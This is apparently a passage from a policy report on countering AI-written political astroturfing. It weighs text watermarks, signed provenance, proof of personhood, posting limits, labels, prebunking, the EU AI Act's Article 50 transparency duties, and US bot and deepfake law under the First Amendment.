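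Companies may lose users if they add watermarks. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped an earlier plan after a survey found that almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users would use it less if it added one. Watermarks can also affect honest users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who only use Claude to tidy up their own writing could find it marked as AI text. According to Anthropic, light proofreading changes too few words for the mark to register, but a translation will carry it, and the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A campaigner who has a chatbot rewrite her own long post may therefore get a mark, while someone who runs fifty fake accounts with a model that adds no watermark will not.

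### Signing genuine messages

Proving that a message is genuine can be easier than proving that another is fake. Suppose an election office signs a notice of the polling date with a private digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the office's public key, and the check fails if somebody changes even one digit of the date. Signed notices could expose lies like the false claim about London's election date that Williams and colleagues had models write, and they would work equally well whether a person or a private model had written the lie.

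For images and other files, an open standard called C2PA stores a signed record of origin in the file's metadata. Camera makers use it, and Anthropic attaches such records to supported files that Claude produces. Plain text has no metadata to hold such a record. A screenshot of a file doesn't keep the record either, so a missing record usually doesn't show where something came from.

A missing signature doesn't show that a political post came from an invented person, because real people don't usually sign their posts either. Asking them to would put anonymous speakers under suspicion. Records of a file's origin can also reveal personal information. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, urged the drafters of the EU's labelling code to keep such information out of metadata by default and to require a record of which tools and models had handled a file.

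### Making fake accounts expensive

Platforms can act against the operator without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the posts. Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for example, applies even if the posts are true. The rule suits astroturfing well, but Meta has to find the network to enforce it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that platforms and AI companies cooperate to identify machine-written content. This would help with hosted models, but not when operators run a model themselves, because platforms then have no AI company to ask.

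Posting limits on new accounts slow an operation down before anyone has identified it. Fifty new accounts that each post 100 times a day produce 5,000 posts a day, and a limit of five per account would cut that to 250. The operator can respond by buying older accounts, and most of the bots in the fox8 network were more than seven years old. But accounts often cost more than text. In the earlier example of a $100,000 campaign, free text would save at most $20,000. If half of the other $80,000 were spent on accounts, a 50 per cent rise in their price would cancel that saving.

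Proof of personhood would go further. A trusted organisation would give each person one digital credential, and platforms would require a different credential for each account. Cryptography can let someone prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing her name or linking her accounts on different sites. Someone who wanted fifty accounts on a platform would have to persuade or pay 49 other people to lend him their credentials. People could still do this, and the Internet Research Agency could have used the credentials of its roughly 400 employees, but the requirement would remove much of the advantage of automation.

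The risk to privacy depends on how the organisation checks that nobody enrols twice. Authorities in several countries have acted against World, a company that scans people's irises for this purpose. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in 2025. Checking government identity documents instead would avoid the scanning but exclude people who don't have them. A dissident may also not trust a promise that nobody can link a credential to its owner. A platform could reduce these problems by making credentials optional and showing posts from accounts without them to fewer people, though anonymous users would then be easier to ignore.

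Government consultations need less drastic measures. An agency could confirm the commenter's email address or phone number before it accepts a comment, and slow down bulk submissions.

### Labels, prebunking and media literacy

Labeling a message as machine-written affects readers' opinions less than one might expect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote the message, others that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. That makes sense if people were judging the arguments. A label might matter more for a post that persuades because a nurse supposedly wrote it, since it would reveal that the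 nurse was invented.

Labels have some effect on whether people believe a claim. Altay and Gilardi (2024) put an "AI-generated" label on news headlines in an experiment with almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label made people rate the headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Kreps and colleagues' warning also lowered credibility, but it covered much more than AI authorship.

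An operator with a private model won't label his posts, and labels on other people's posts could make his seem more believable. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers were slightly more likely to believe false headlines without them. WITNESS similarly worries that inconsistent labels under the EU's scheme will distort how much people trust unlabelled material.

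Prebunking teaches people about manipulation before they meet it, and it works without the cooperation of whoever wrote the text. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. Within a day, viewers were about 5 per cent better on average at recognising a trick in a test question. A strength of the campaign is that it reached ordinary users in their normal surroundings, but people who recognise a trick in a quiz may not resist it in a feed. Many synthetic posts, such as a calm, accurate message from an invented social worker, also contain no such trick to recognise.

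Media literacy has had larger effects in surveys. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave Americans Facebook's tips for spotting false news, and the share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 per cent. Belief in mainstream news also fell, but by less, and that drop had disappeared in a follow-up survey some weeks later.

Even a small loss of trust in true posts can outweigh the benefit of a course that reduces belief in false ones, because most of what people read isn't false. Suppose that 20 posts in every 1,000 are false, and that a course reduces belief in false posts by 8 percentage points and in true ones by 1 point. For every 1,000 posts, a typical reader will then believe 1.6 fewer false posts and 9.8 fewer true ones. The course may still be worthwhile if the false posts are dangerous, but one that only teaches suspicion is likely to do harm. Studies should therefore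 always report the effect on belief in true posts.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the most extensive law on labelling machine-written text. Companies whose text-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so all the duties in the table are now in force. The duties fall on "providers", who develop AI systems and offer them or put them to use under their own name, and "deployers", who use the systems for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes. The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts.

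| Duty | Who must comply | Does it reach a 30-token political post? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of systems that interact directly with people, including social media bots | Yes, if a bot replies to someone by itself; no, if a person reviews and sends the text |
| Mark output so that software can detect it | Providers of systems that generate text | The EU's voluntary code does not require a watermark below 200 tokens |
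| Label published text on matters of public interest | Deployers | Yes, if it conveys facts or opinions, unless it has had proper human review and someone takes editorial responsibility |

The code of practice in the second row is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the part on marking and detection. Signatories must also offer a way to check for their marks, generally free of charge. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the exemption for texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This exemption covers most tweets and many comments.

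Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, a computer scientist who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. Anthropic found no loss of quality in its own tests, so the exemption may be wider than necessary. The exemption also prevents detection by pooling posts, because a hundred short posts without watermarks contain no more signal than one.

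The labelling duty looks stronger on paper, because it applies to text of any length. Politics counts as a matter of public interest, and a text that conveys an opinion counts as informing the public. An operator couldn't avoid the duty by glancing at each draft, because the reviewer has to understand the subject and check the facts. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility should also be publicly identifiable, a condition that a covert operation can't honestly meet.

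A man who runs fifty accounts purely out of his own convictions probably has no duty to label anything. heise's *AI Transparency* reported that the Commission's draft guidelines would have required a label on privately made content that could influence political opinion once it spread on social platforms. The final version instead lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media among the uses the law doesn't cover. This exemption doesn't apply if somebody pays him.

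A company in Moscow that fine-tunes a model and aims its posts at German voters would be a deployer under the law because it intends people in the EU to read the posts, and probably also a provider because it has adapted a system for its own use. It would therefore have to mark and label its own propaganda or face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a company would ignore the rule. An authority would have to identify the company before fining it, and might never collect the money.

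The first draft of the code, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), called for developers to build marking into the weights of open models during training. When it looked as if later drafts would drop this, WITNESS objected that people using open weights informally would have no obligations at any point, even if they set out to spread disinformation. It proposed that developers mark models during training, that people who fine-tune them preserve the marks where they can, and that hosting sites check for them. Preserving the marks is the weak step because it depends on the goodwill of the people the rule is meant to stop.

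The final code recommends that models carry a watermark, according to the law firm PLMJ. But the European Commission says Article 50 covers open-source systems, not models on their own, and it only encourages model developers to add marks. Meta and Mistral publish open weights, and their signatures on the code don't change copies that people have already downloaded.

Platforms have few duties towards text either. A site that only carries other people's posts isn't a deployer, and the Commission encourages it to preserve labels but doesn't require it to. The Digital Services Act mentions prominent markings as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but only for images, audio and video. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that text can't be a "deepfake" under the AI Act and that nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will enforce the new rules.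 *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) argues that the Act's transparency rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't address the wider threats to European democracies by themselves. The rules will probably improve transparency only slightly for short posts from private models.

### American law and the First Amendment

The United States has no general federal duty to label machine-written political text. California has had a law on bots since July 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California to influence a vote, with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. Disclosing the bot avoids liability. The law covers plain text, but it defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or almost all automated. An operator who reads each draft and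 posts it manually could argue that the law doesn't apply.

By 2025, more than two dozen US states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. These laws mostly cover fabricated images, audio and video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. A written comment from an invented citizen imitates no real person, so these laws usually don't cover it.

Extending these laws to text would raise First Amendment problems. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it held that a false statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. A state would therefore struggle to ban false political posts broadly or require all political writers to give their names. A narrow duty to disclose bots has a better chance of surviving a challenge, but it would be harder to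 defend a rule requiring campaigners to label their own opinions because software helped phrase them.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on fabricated video, both passed the year before. The judge ruled that one, which restricted deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to block or label such content, and the judge ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post.

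Foreign operations have less protection, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Prosecutors can also charge people for how they run an operation instead of for what they post. In 2018 the Justice Department charged the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and some of them with identity theft, but none of the 13 has stood trial.

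Seizing infrastructure has had more practical effect. In 2024 the department seized two domains that the Russian bot farm had used for the email addresses behind its fake accounts. The legal case relied on sanctions and money-laundering law, so the department did not have to prove that a language model had written any of the posts.
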